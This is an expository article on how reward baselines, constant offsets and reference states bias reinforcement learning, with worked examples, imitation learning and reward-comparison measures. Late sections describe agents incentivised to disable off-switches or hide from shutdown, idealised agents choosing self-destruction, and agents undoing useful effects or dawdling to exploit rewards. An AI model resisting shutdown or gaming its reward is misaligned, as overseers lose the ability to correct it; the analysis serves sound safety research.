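# Biases introduced by reward baselines in reinforcement learning and how they are analysed

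## Baselines, offsets and three kinds of bias

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. A baseline is a reference amount that the designer subtracts from a reward, a sum of rewards or a penalty before the program learns from it. An offset is a constant that the designer adds to every reward or to every estimate of future reward. Engineers use both frequently, mostly to make learning faster and steadier. Both are often harmless, as engineers usually assume, but a subtraction at the wrong point in the calculation can change which behaviour counts as best or push the learning rule in the wrong direction. It can also send many training runs to a poor result even if the rule remains correct on average.

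The Stanford CS 224R lecture *Policy Gradients* shows why a designer might subtract a baseline from the reward. In its example, a simulated humanoid earns reward in proportion to its forward speed. In four attempts, it falls forwards, stumbles slowly forwards, walks steadily and runs. All four earn a positive reward, so a rule that strengthens any rewarded behaviour will also strengthen falling over. If the designer first subtracts the average reward of the four attempts, the rule will instead weaken the behaviour that produced below-average rewards.

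### A decision with two actions

Researchers usually state reinforcement learning problems as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

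Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction. It can stop, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, or continue into a corridor, which earns 0. In the corridor, its only action earns 2 and ends the task. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return G is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Stopping has a return of 1. Continuing has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so continuing is the better action. The value function is the expected return under a given policy, either from a state, V(s), or from a state and an action, Q(s, a). If the robot tosses a fair coin at the junction, V is the average of 1 and 1.8, which is 1.4. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the value of its state:

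A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Under the coin-toss policy continuing has an advantage of +0.4 and stopping an advantage of −0.4.

### Two learning rules

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), learns values and lets the policy follow from them. The program keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action, mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, and after each step corrects the estimate that it used:

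Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the step size, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The term in square brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one.

REINFORCE adjusts the policy directly. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the rule its name and its standard analysis. In modern notation, with θ for the parameters of the policy π:

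θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Williams spelled out the name REINFORCE as "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The characteristic eligibility is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more likely. The offset reinforcement is the return minus a baseline b, and it sets the sign of the update and scales its size. The update makes the action more likely if the return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Rules of this family use sampled actions to estimate the policy gradient, the direction in which expected return rises.

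The robot's policy needs only one parameter, θ, the log-odds of continuing. If p is the probability of continuing, the direction factor is 1 − p after the robot continues and −p after it stops. Under the coin-toss policy (p = 0.5), these values are +0.5 and −0.5.

### Where a baseline or offset can enter

The reward itself is the most obvious place. A designer who wants the robot to hurry may subtract a fixed amount on every step.

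A penalty for side effects uses another kind of baseline, a reference state with which the designer compares the actual state. If the robot loses 1 point when its first step leaves it anywhere other than the junction, continuing now returns 0.8 and stopping still returns 1, so stopping is better. If the designer changes only the reference state, from the junction to the corridor, the penalty applies to stopping instead. Continuing then returns 1.8 and stopping returns 0, so continuing is better.

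The initial value estimates act as an offset. The same Q-learning program can try different actions first depending on whether its table starts with all zeros or all fives. *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, treats optimistic initial values and baselines as separate techniques in the same chapter.

The last place is the weight on a policy update, the G − b in REINFORCE. This is what most researchers mean by an unqualified "baseline". A baseline here can cancel an offset introduced elsewhere. *Policy-gradient methods*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, reproduces a test with ten actions whose expected rewards were centred around +4 instead of zero. The upward shift had no effect on a learner that subtracted the running average of its rewards, since the average rose with them. Without the baseline, the learner performed much worse, even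 though the shift did not change which action was best.

### Changed objective, biased update, skewed learning path

The harm that a baseline can do comes in three kinds, and the robot can suffer each of them.

A baseline or offset changes the objective when it alters which policy is optimal. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, stopping immediately returns 0 and continuing returns −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, because continuing incurs the subtraction on two steps instead of one. Stopping becomes the better action, so even a flawless learner will find the wrong policy. Subtracting 1 just once from each return would have preserved the gap of 0.8 between the two actions.

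With a biased update, the objective is still the intended one, but the average update no longer points along its gradient. Williams's analysis requires that the baseline be independent of the action it helps to score, given the state and the parameters. Suppose that a designer breaks this condition and subtracts a separate forecast for each action. If the forecasts are perfect, 1.8 for continuing and 1 for stopping, every difference is zero and the robot learns nothing, even though it still stops half the time. Imperfect forecasts can be worse. With a forecast of 2 for continuing and 0.5 for stopping, the average change in θ, at a step size of 1, is

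0.5 × (1.8 − 2) × 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = −0.175

The true gradient is +0.2, so the robot learns to stop. The same condition explains why some language-model training methods that Lambert describes compare an answer's score with the average score of only the other answers to the same prompt. Leaving out the answer's own score keeps the update unbiased.

When a baseline skews the learning path, the average update is still correct, but the baseline changes which policy learning tends to reach. Suppose the baseline is a single number that does not depend on the action. The table shows how θ changes after one trial starting from the coin-toss policy, again with a step size of 1.

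| Baseline | Change after continuing | Change after stopping | Average change | Distance of each change from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9 | −0.5 | +0.2 | 0.7 |
| 1.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 2.8 | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | 0.7 |

All three baselines give the correct average. But with a baseline of 0, every action the robot takes becomes more likely, even a bad one, so an unlucky start makes further bad actions more likely. About 22% of runs will begin with three stops in a row, which cuts the probability of continuing from 50% to about 24%. With a baseline of 1.4, the same three stops raise it to about 66%. Williams described the effect in 1992 for a learner with two possible outputs and rewards that are always positive. Without a baseline, the learner performs a kind of biased random walk and may settle permanently on the worse output. With a baseline between the two rewards,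 every update moves towards the better output. Chung, Thomas and colleagues call the self-reinforcing tendency "committal behaviour" in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020).

### Bias, variance and prejudice

In statistics, an estimate is biased if its average differs from the quantity it estimates. Only the biased update fits that definition exactly. A changed objective and a skewed learning path are biases in the looser sense that they push the outcome in a particular direction. None of the three involves social bias, the unfair treatment of groups of people, and all three can occur in a program that plays solitaire.

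Variance is the scatter of individual updates around their average. The usual way to reduce it is to average over more trials before each update, but this does not correct a changed objective or a biased update of the kind above. Skewed learning paths are harder to separate from variance because they also arise from random draws. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) points out that a baseline that ignores the action has no effect on an exact gradient, so very large batches should weaken the skew as well. Skew is still distinct from variance. In the table, baselines of 0 and 2.8 produce updates with the same average and scatter, but the first makes the robot repeat its last action and the second makes it switch. Chung and colleagues used this symmetry in their experiments by comparing pairs of baselines at equal distances above and below the one with the least variance,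 and the paired learners behaved differently.

### How the baseline became a tool for reducing variance

The idea goes back at least to Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984). Sutton called it reinforcement comparison. The learner keeps a running estimate of the expected reward and learns from the difference between the reward it receives and that estimate. According to Williams, this version beat all the others Sutton tried in his simulations with very small networks. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add that Sutton proposed the average reward as the comparison term without an analytical reason.

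Williams developed the theory in a 1988 report and the 1992 paper. He proved that the average REINFORCE update moves in a direction that increases expected reward, whatever the baseline, as long as the baseline meets the independence condition. Because all such baselines give the same average update, Williams noted that the average can't be used to choose between them.

In 1990 Peter Dayan worked out the baseline that minimizes variance for problems with two actions. It weights each action's reward by the probability of the other action, so it generally differs from the average reward. For a robot that already continues 90% of the time, the average return is 1.72 and Dayan's baseline is 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.08. His simulations suggested that learning is only slightly faster with this baseline than with the average reward.

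Weaver and Tao extended the analysis to tasks with delayed rewards. Designers at the time often reduced variance by discounting future rewards heavily, which biases the gradient estimate, so a baseline that reduced variance without adding bias was attractive. Weaver and Tao proved that the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor approaches 1. In a test problem with three states, the best baseline rose from about 0.6 of the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 to almost exactly the average at 0.99. They also trained 100 controllers with an average-reward baseline to swing a simulated two-link gymnast. Apart from a few bad runs, these converged to policies about as good as the best one the researchers had written by hand. Controllers trained without the baseline reached that level far less reliably.

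Standard optimisation theory also gave researchers reason to focus on variance. For a method that follows noisy gradients, the usual guarantee of progress per step depends on the average gradient, the curvature of the objective and the variance of the estimate. Of these, a baseline can change only the variance. Chung and colleagues observe that earlier work had hardly studied any other effect, and Lambert and the Stanford course still teach the baseline as an unbiased way to reduce variance.

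That description is correct but incomplete. The paper in which Williams proved that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged also reported that the choice of baseline could make a big difference to "qualitative behavior". *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* shows that lower variance cannot explain why the baseline helps in natural policy gradient methods, which rescale each update by how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. In these methods, the variance is unbounded with or without a baseline. Its proofs show that the baseline helps by making updates less aggressive.

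### The order of checks

An analyst who suspects that a baseline or offset is causing problems can save work by first checking whether it changes the objective. This means comparing the returns of the competing policies with and without it. If the policies' ranking changes, improving the learning algorithm will only produce the wrong policy sooner.

The analyst next checks the value estimates, because they determine which actions a Q-learning program tries and because many policy-gradient methods take their baseline from them. The analyst then checks the expected update, in particular whether the baseline depends on the action it scores. If the expected update is sound, the analyst still has to check the learning path. A single successful run is little evidence about that path, so the analyst has to repeat the training and count how often it ends with a poor policy.

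Whether a baseline can bias the update depends on how the action is defined. Suppose a language model has written half an answer. If each word is an action, the half already written is part of the state, and the baseline for the next word can depend on it without biasing the update. If the whole answer is one action, that half is part of the action, and a baseline that depends on it can bias the update.

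## How a constant added to every reward changes the best policy

Adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is optimal in a continuing task, which never ends. It can change the optimal policy in an episodic task, which ends when the agent reaches a terminal state.

### Tasks that never end

Let G′ be the return G after the designer has added c to every reward. Then

G′ = (r₀ + c) + γ(r₁ + c) + γ²(r₂ + c) + … = G + c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = G + c/(1 − γ)

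The last step holds for any γ below 1. The extra amount c/(1 − γ) contains no state, action or policy, so every value rises by it:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, every value goes up by 10. The differences between action values don't change, so the best action in each state and the ranking of policies stay the same.

### Tasks that can end

In an episodic task the sum stops when the episode does. If the episode lasts N steps, the constant contributes

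c(1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, adding c to every reward changes the discounted return by c for a one-step episode, about 4.10c for five steps and 10c for an episode that never ends. A positive constant therefore rewards the agent for staying in the task, and a negative one penalises it for staying.

Suppose the delivery robot is now in a longer corridor with two exits. It can leave at once for a reward of 1. It can go on to the second exit and leave on the fifth step for a reward of 2, which is worth 0.9⁴ × 2 = 1.312 at the start. Or it can roam for ever and earn 0. Leaving on step five is best. After the designer adds c to every reward, the three returns are:

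- leave at once: 1 + c
- leave on step five: 1.312 + 4.095c
- never leave: 10c

If the designer subtracts 0.2 per step to make the robot hurry, the returns become 0.8, 0.493 and −2, and the robot should take the first exit. If the designer adds 0.3, they become 1.3, 2.541 and 3, and the robot should never leave.

The best policy changes at the values of c where neighbouring policies have equal returns. Leaving at once becomes better than leaving on step five when c falls below −0.312/3.095, or about −0.10, so a negative constant about a tenth the size of the smaller prize is enough to change the best policy. Never leaving becomes better than leaving on step five when c rises above 1.312/5.905, or about 0.22. This second threshold can be checked at the exit, where the robot's return is 2 + c for leaving and 10c for staying, which are equal at c = 2/9.

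Adding a constant to every reward can leave the best policy unchanged even in a task that ends. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the condition that all possible trajectories from each state must have the same length. A task that always runs for exactly 100 steps meets this condition, but typical episodic tasks, with a goal to reach or a failure to avoid, do not.

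The slides also contain two reward functions that happen to differ by a constant. An agent on a grid has to reach a goal square as quickly as possible, without discounting. The first function gives 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. An agent that steps away and back again for ever gets 1 on every second step, so it does better by never arriving. The second function gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step, which is the first function minus 1. Now the agent does best by going straight to the goal. Knox still counts the second function as misaligned, because its return measures wrong steps instead of time, and because the designer may be mistaken about which steps lead to the goal. If the reward is instead −1 on every step until the goal, the constant is the whole reward and the return measures time directly.

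### Potential-based shaping and the terminal state

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell identified a kind of extra reward that leaves the optimal policies alone. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, for instance a higher number nearer the exit. Each step from s to s′ then earns the additional reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping can use any potential without changing which policies are optimal, though a badly chosen one may slow learning. No other kind of added reward has this property in every MDP, a result that De Asis, Elsayed and He recall in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (2026).

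Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works through the sum for an episode that starts in s₀ and stops in s_N. The potential of every state in between enters twice with the same discount, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The last term is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. In a continuing task, the middle term shrinks to zero as N grows if the potential is bounded. In an episodic task, the middle term remains and depends on where and when the agent finishes.

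Grześ gives a counterexample with two terminal states. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, so the second is better. The potential is 0 at the starting state, 1,000 at the first terminal state and 10 at the second. With shaping, entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ. The worse state therefore gives the higher return whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the returns are 900 for the first and 109 for the second.

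Setting the potential to zero at whatever state the episode ends in fixes the problem, even when a time limit cuts the episode off. That state can keep its usual potential in other episodes that pass through it. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the final step, but this only moves the problem to the potentials of the states just before the end.

### Correcting the last reward

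The zero rule shows how to add a constant to an episodic task safely. Give every non-terminal state the same potential, Φ = −c/(1 − γ). A step between two such states then earns

γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c

which is the constant the designer wanted. The final step leads to a state with potential zero, so it earns

0 − Φ = c/(1 − γ)

The last reward therefore needs a shift of c/(1 − γ), not c. De Asis and colleagues derive this result to apply reward centring, which subtracts a running average reward, to tasks that end. They explain it by treating the terminal state as an endless loop with zero reward. In a continuing task, the constant would also apply to every step of that loop, so the larger final shift adds all of those amounts at once.

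The table applies the correction to the robot with two exits.

| Course of action | Original return | −0.2 on every step | −0.2, last reward corrected | +0.3 on every step | +0.3, last reward corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 1 | 0.8 | −1 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Leave on step five | 1.312 | 0.493 | −0.688 | 2.541 | 4.312 |
| Never leave | 0 | −2 | −2 | 3 | 3 |

With the correction, all three returns move by the same amount, −2 or +3, so leaving on step five stays best. The shift at the final step is ten times the ordinary one at γ = 0.9 and a hundred times at γ = 0.99, so omitting it causes a large error.

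The formula fails without discounting because 1 − γ is zero. A constant added to the reward on every step then adds up without limit, and no fixed final amount can balance it. De Asis and colleagues give a second form, which shifts ordinary rewards by (1 − γ) times a constant and the last reward by the full constant. At γ = 1 only the last reward changes, which leaves the best policy the same if every episode ends.

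### An idealised agent that can end its own existence

The reward of zero after an episode ends, which the added constant does not shift, also matters in the theory of general agents. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment, although no computer can run it exactly. It describes its environment with semimeasures, which assign probabilities that may sum to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it stops observing and acting. They prove that an agent that maximises expected return treats death exactly like a state where the reward is 0 for ever. This 0 arises because a future without observations adds nothing to the return, not because a designer chose it.

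The central results concern a version of the agent that already knows its true environment. If its rewards are bounded and never negative, it will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some action has a nonzero value. If its rewards are bounded and always negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from every reward moves the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and changes death from the worst outcome to the best.

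With an intermediate shift, whether the agent prefers death should depend on the future it expects. Value in this theory is a weighted average of future rewards, so with rewards from −0.5 to 0.5 the agent would choose death only if the best future it could expect averaged less than zero. The designer can remove the effect by adding an explicit death state whose reward shifts by the same constant as all the others. This is equivalent to correcting the last reward, but with the correction spread over the time after death.

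Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that it would be hard to design a reasonably safe means of self-destruction. They also warn that computable agents may behave differently from the ideal ones in the proofs.

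Another of their theorems suggests that the safeguard is less dependable. AIXI itself has to learn its environment, and it observes only histories in which it has survived, so its estimate of the risk of death along the path it takes falls towards zero, even if the risk is real. It may still believe that some untried action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. Whether a learning agent acts on the incentive therefore depends on its beliefs about death as well as on the sign of its rewards.

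### Rewards learned from demonstrations

The choice of reward formula can also introduce an offset unintentionally. In adversarial imitation learning, the designer trains a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish an expert's steps from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert. One common reward formula in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Another is log D, which is never positive. Both increase with D, but they can teach different behaviour.

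In episodic tasks, adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy, as Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018). The usual adversarial imitation learning methods implicitly assign a reward of 0 after an episode ends. A reward function that is always positive therefore encourages the agent to prolong the episode, however badly it imitates the expert, and one that is always negative encourages it to end the episode early.

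The paper's smallest example has a first state, a second state and a goal. The expert moves from the first to the second and then to the goal. A dawdling agent goes back from the second state to the first once before it finishes. The move from first to second makes up half of the steps in both trajectories, so an ideal discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the dawdler's, which gives D = 2/3. The backward move never occurs in the demonstration, so its D and its reward are both 0. With the paper's base-10 logarithms, the two forward moves have rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48. At γ = 0.99, the expert's trajectory returns about 0.77 and the dawdler's about 1.06, so the agent does better by not copying the expert, even with an ideal discriminator.

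Kostrikov and colleagues tested the effect of the offset alone on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot whose rewards include a bonus for surviving. They used an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so the agent earned the same positive reward on every step and learned nothing from any demonstration. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to imitate.

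The opposite case is a task that the agent should finish quickly. On two simulated robot-arm tasks of this kind, with 600 human demonstrations, the positive formula failed completely. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign. But early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's poor attempts from the demonstrations, so most rewards are negative, and agents commonly learn to end the episode early.

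Kostrikov and colleagues' solution is to learn the reward for the time after the end as well. They add an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, to the expert's and the agent's trajectories, and mark it with an extra input to the discriminator. The final return becomes

r(s_T, a_T) + γr(absorbing)/(1 − γ)

Adding c to every learned reward, including the absorbing one, changes this expression by c + γc/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ), which is the correction derived above. Training was much less stable when the researchers used this formula directly than when they let the value estimates accumulate the amount step by step. With the absorbing state, their method quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations on the robot-arm tasks.

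Later work has mostly supported this approach. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) distinguishes survival bias from termination bias and proposes reward functions that can take both signs to fix both. Kostrikov and colleagues saw episodes end early with such a formula, which suggests that allowing both signs is not always enough. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic tasks, turns their example into a paired test. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, and the agent can end either task early. An algorithm biased towards early endings will do badly on the first and well on the second, so both tasks are needed to reveal the bias.

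*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) compared reward formulas in environments whose episodes vary in length. Without an absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better than the alternatives. This advantage disappeared when an absorbing state was added, which means that the bias had caused much of it.

The same mistake appears in newer methods. IQ-Learn learns action values directly, leaving the reward implicit, and treats absorbing states as having zero value. *LS-IQ* (2023) found that this kept the agent from consistently reaching the goal and proposed an update that learns the value of absorbing states. *RAPID* (2025) applied LS-IQ, including its treatment of absorbing states, to drone navigation.

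In robot manipulation, success often ends the episode, and *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes the risk that an agent can keep collecting positive rewards and never finish. It describes an existing fix that sets an upper bound on the learned reward and subtracts that bound, so that every reward is negative. This deliberate constant shift suits tasks where ending means success, but in a task where ending means falling over, it would encourage the agent to fall.

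### Measures that ignore constant shifts

Researchers who learn a reward function want to know how far it is from the intended one. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading, because two functions can look very different and still produce the same behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which requires no policy training. It first replaces each reward function R with a standard version:

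C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random, and E is the average over the draws. This step cancels any potential-based shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen distribution of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1.

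The first step removes a constant c, since c + γc − c − γc = 0. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) attributes the insensitivity to shifts to the correlation, which would also remove a constant. Gleave and colleagues state their results for discounted tasks that never end, where ignoring a constant is correct. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes shifts as "policy-preserving", which is true for continuing tasks but not for the robot with two exits.

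A very small task can test whether EPIC misses the difference. A robot in a single live state can stay for a reward of 0 or leave for a reward of 1. Once it leaves, it remains in an ended state where the reward is always 0. With γ = 0.9, leaving at once returns 1 and staying forever returns 0. If the designer adds 0.3 to every reward except those in the ended state, leaving at once returns 1.3 and staying forever returns 3, so the best policy changes from leaving to staying.

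The outcome depends on what the analyst enters for the ended state. If the second reward function is higher by 0.3 everywhere, including the ended state, the EPIC distance is 0. That is correct for a continuing task but wrong for training code that pays nothing after the end. If the function is higher by 0.3 only in the live state, the standard version changes by

γc × (1 − p) for a step that leads to the live state

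−γc × p for a step that leads to the ended state

where p is the probability of drawing the live state. In effect EPIC now registers a bonus for staying alive. With both states and all pairs of states equally likely, the distance comes to about 0.25.

EPIC can therefore miss the shift in two ways. First, a learned reward model outputs a number for every state, including terminal ones, and the analyst may compare these numbers even though the training code never gives them to the agent as rewards. Second, the analyst may sample only steps between non-terminal states, in which case p is 1 and the difference is zero. Gleave and colleagues' guarantee that a small distance means a small loss of return does not cover this second case, because it requires the sample to include every kind of step that the two optimal policies take.

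Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of measures with a stronger guarantee: the distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. One version replaces the reward for each action with its average value of

R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

where V is the value function of some fixed policy, and then scales the results to a common size. For a constant shift in a continuing task, V rises by c/(1 − γ) and the constant cancels. In the small exit task, take V from a policy that stays or leaves with equal probability. The standardised rewards are −0.091 for staying and +0.091 for leaving. After the designer adds 0.3 in the live state only, they are +0.155 and −0.155. Once scaled, the two reward functions are exact opposites, as far apart as the measure allows. This is the right verdict, because a policy that is more likely to leave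 is better under the first function and worse under the second.

EPIC's figure of 0.25 is much lower because EPIC is designed to leave out the task's transition probabilities. This helps an analyst who doesn't know where the agent will operate, but makes EPIC less accurate when the task is known. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random MDPs and found a correlation of 0.778 between EPIC distance and the return lost by optimising the wrong function, compared with 0.856 for STARC with the same choice of norms. STARC still needs a correct description of the ended state. If the analyst adds 0.3 to the reward in that state too, the STARC distance is also zero.

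Gleave and colleagues also tested a cruder measure that can detect the added constant. It takes the correlation between the two returns of whole episodes and converts it to a distance in the same way. The constant adds more to the returns of longer episodes, so it can change the correlation. For the three courses of action in the two-exit example, weighted equally, adding 0.3 to every reward gives a correlation of −0.53 and a distance of 0.87. They preferred EPIC because, with random starting states, potential-based shaping can make the episode measure almost arbitrarily large or small. An analyst who only wants to check for a constant shift can avoid that difficulty by starting every episode in the same state.

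## Rewards measured against a reference state: side-effect penalties and compensation for shutdown

A side-effect penalty varies with how far the world has moved from a reference state, so it can change the best policy even in a task that never ends. Designers use such penalties because they can't list every kind of damage in advance. For example, an agent rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase in its path.

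Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward for each step as

r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

Here s′ is the state after the step, b is the reference state, d measures how far s′ deviates from b, and β is a weight. β has to be high enough that the penalty for breaking the vase exceeds the reward for the time saved, but low enough that an agent asked for an omelette still breaks eggs.

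### Three reference states

Designers mostly choose between three references:

- **Starting state:** the state in which the agent found the world.
- **Inaction:** the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the state the world would now be in if the agent had acted as it did up to the last step and then done nothing on that step.

A conveyor belt example, adapted from one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments with simpler numbers, shows how they differ. The belt carries a vase, which falls off the end and breaks on step 3 if nobody touches it. A robot earns 1 for taking the vase off the belt on step 1. If it puts the vase back on step 2, the vase breaks on step 4. The task lasts ten steps, without discounting. The deviation is 1 whenever the vase is intact in one state and broken in the other, and β is 0.2.

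| Reference | Rescue the vase and keep it | Rescue it, then put it back | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Starting state | 1 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Inaction | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction with forecasts | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

The starting state gives the right result here only because the owner wants the vase to stay as it was. Suppose instead that the owner is throwing the vase away and the robot earns its 1 point for an unrelated errand. If the robot leaves the vase alone, the vase breaks on step 3 and the robot loses 0.2 on each of eight steps, for a total of −0.6. If it takes the vase off the belt, it keeps the full 1. The penalty therefore gives the robot an incentive to interfere with a process it did not start.

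The inaction reference removes this incentive, since the unwanted vase breaks in the reference world too. But in the rescue task it creates an incentive to offset, or undo the agent's own useful effects. The vase breaks in the reference world, so the robot is penalised at every later step on which the rescued vase is still whole. It scores higher by collecting the reward and then letting the vase break.

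With stepwise inaction, the robot is penalised for a change at most once, so it gains nothing by reversing a rescue. But the plain version misses delayed harm. When the robot puts the vase back, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would not have saved it. The usual remedy is to simulate what would follow if the robot did nothing from now on, once from the actual state and once from the reference state, and compare the two forecasts. In the last row of the table, the robot receives a penalty of 0.2 for the rescue and another 0.2 for putting the vase back, so keeping it is best.

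### Measuring the deviation

A real task needs a more general measure than the state of one vase. Krakovna and colleagues start from reachability. R(x; y) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps that the best route from x to y takes. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The simplest deviation measure is 1 − R(s; b), the difficulty of getting from s back to the reference state b. Its serious flaw is that any irreversible change raises it to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no extra penalty for breaking a hundred.

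Relative reachability corrects this by counting how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; b) = average over all states x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose there are ten states, all reachable from the reference state, and distance doesn't matter. If pushing a box to the side puts two states out of reach and pushing it into a corner puts six out of reach, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.6 before weighting. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases if the agent can't return to the reference state after either push.

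Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and penalise any change in how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here ∅ is the action of doing nothing, λ is the weight, and Qᵢ is the value of an action for auxiliary reward function i. The method relies on a correlation between goals. For example, breaking a machine hampers almost every goal that involves it, including the one the designer meant but failed to write down.

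The zero value of a terminal state also matters here. The agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal once the episode ends, so the fraction equals 1 and finishing a task worth 1 yields 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, this reward is negative and the agent never finishes the task.

Relative reachability penalises only losses, while AUP penalises gains too. Turner and colleagues chose to penalise gains because of cases where doing nothing would lead to someone switching the agent off. Hiding from that person would increase what the agent can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply. But, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, AUP also penalises the agent for improvements that the designer would welcome.

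Without forecasts, even a penalty on gains can be far too small. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Comparing disabling the switch now with waiting one step gives a difference of only 1, because the agent could still disable it on the next step. Comparing disabling the switch with being shut down gives a difference of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

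### Experiments in grid worlds and SafeLife

Krakovna and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in small grid worlds, combining each reference with each deviation measure and averaging scores over 20 runs. They scored the intended behaviour 1 and the unwanted behaviour 0. For each penalty, they picked the weight with the highest true performance. A designer could not observe true performance in practice, so the scores are best cases.

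In the sushi task, a belt carries a dish to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. An agent without a penalty scored 0.8. When the penalty used the starting state as its reference, agents with relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 because they took the sushi off the belt. With either inaction reference, agents scored close to 1 under every penalty. In the vase task, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98. Adding relative reachability with discounting and the inaction reference reduced the score to 0, because the agent rescued the vase and then put it back. Switching to stepwise inaction restored the good behaviour. So did using a version of relative reachability that ignored distance and counted only losses. The agent can reverse the rescue, so this version doesn't penalise it, and the agent has no penalty to reduce by putting the vase back.

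Turner and colleagues built AUP agents with 30 random auxiliary functions and changed one design choice at a time. In five tests, the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, avoid bumping into a person, leave its off-switch alone, rescue a vase without putting it back on the belt, and let a pallet pass.

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| AUP with stepwise inaction and forecasts | None |
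| AUP with the starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP with inaction | Vase |
| AUP penalising losses only | Off-switch |
| AUP without forecasts | Off-switch |
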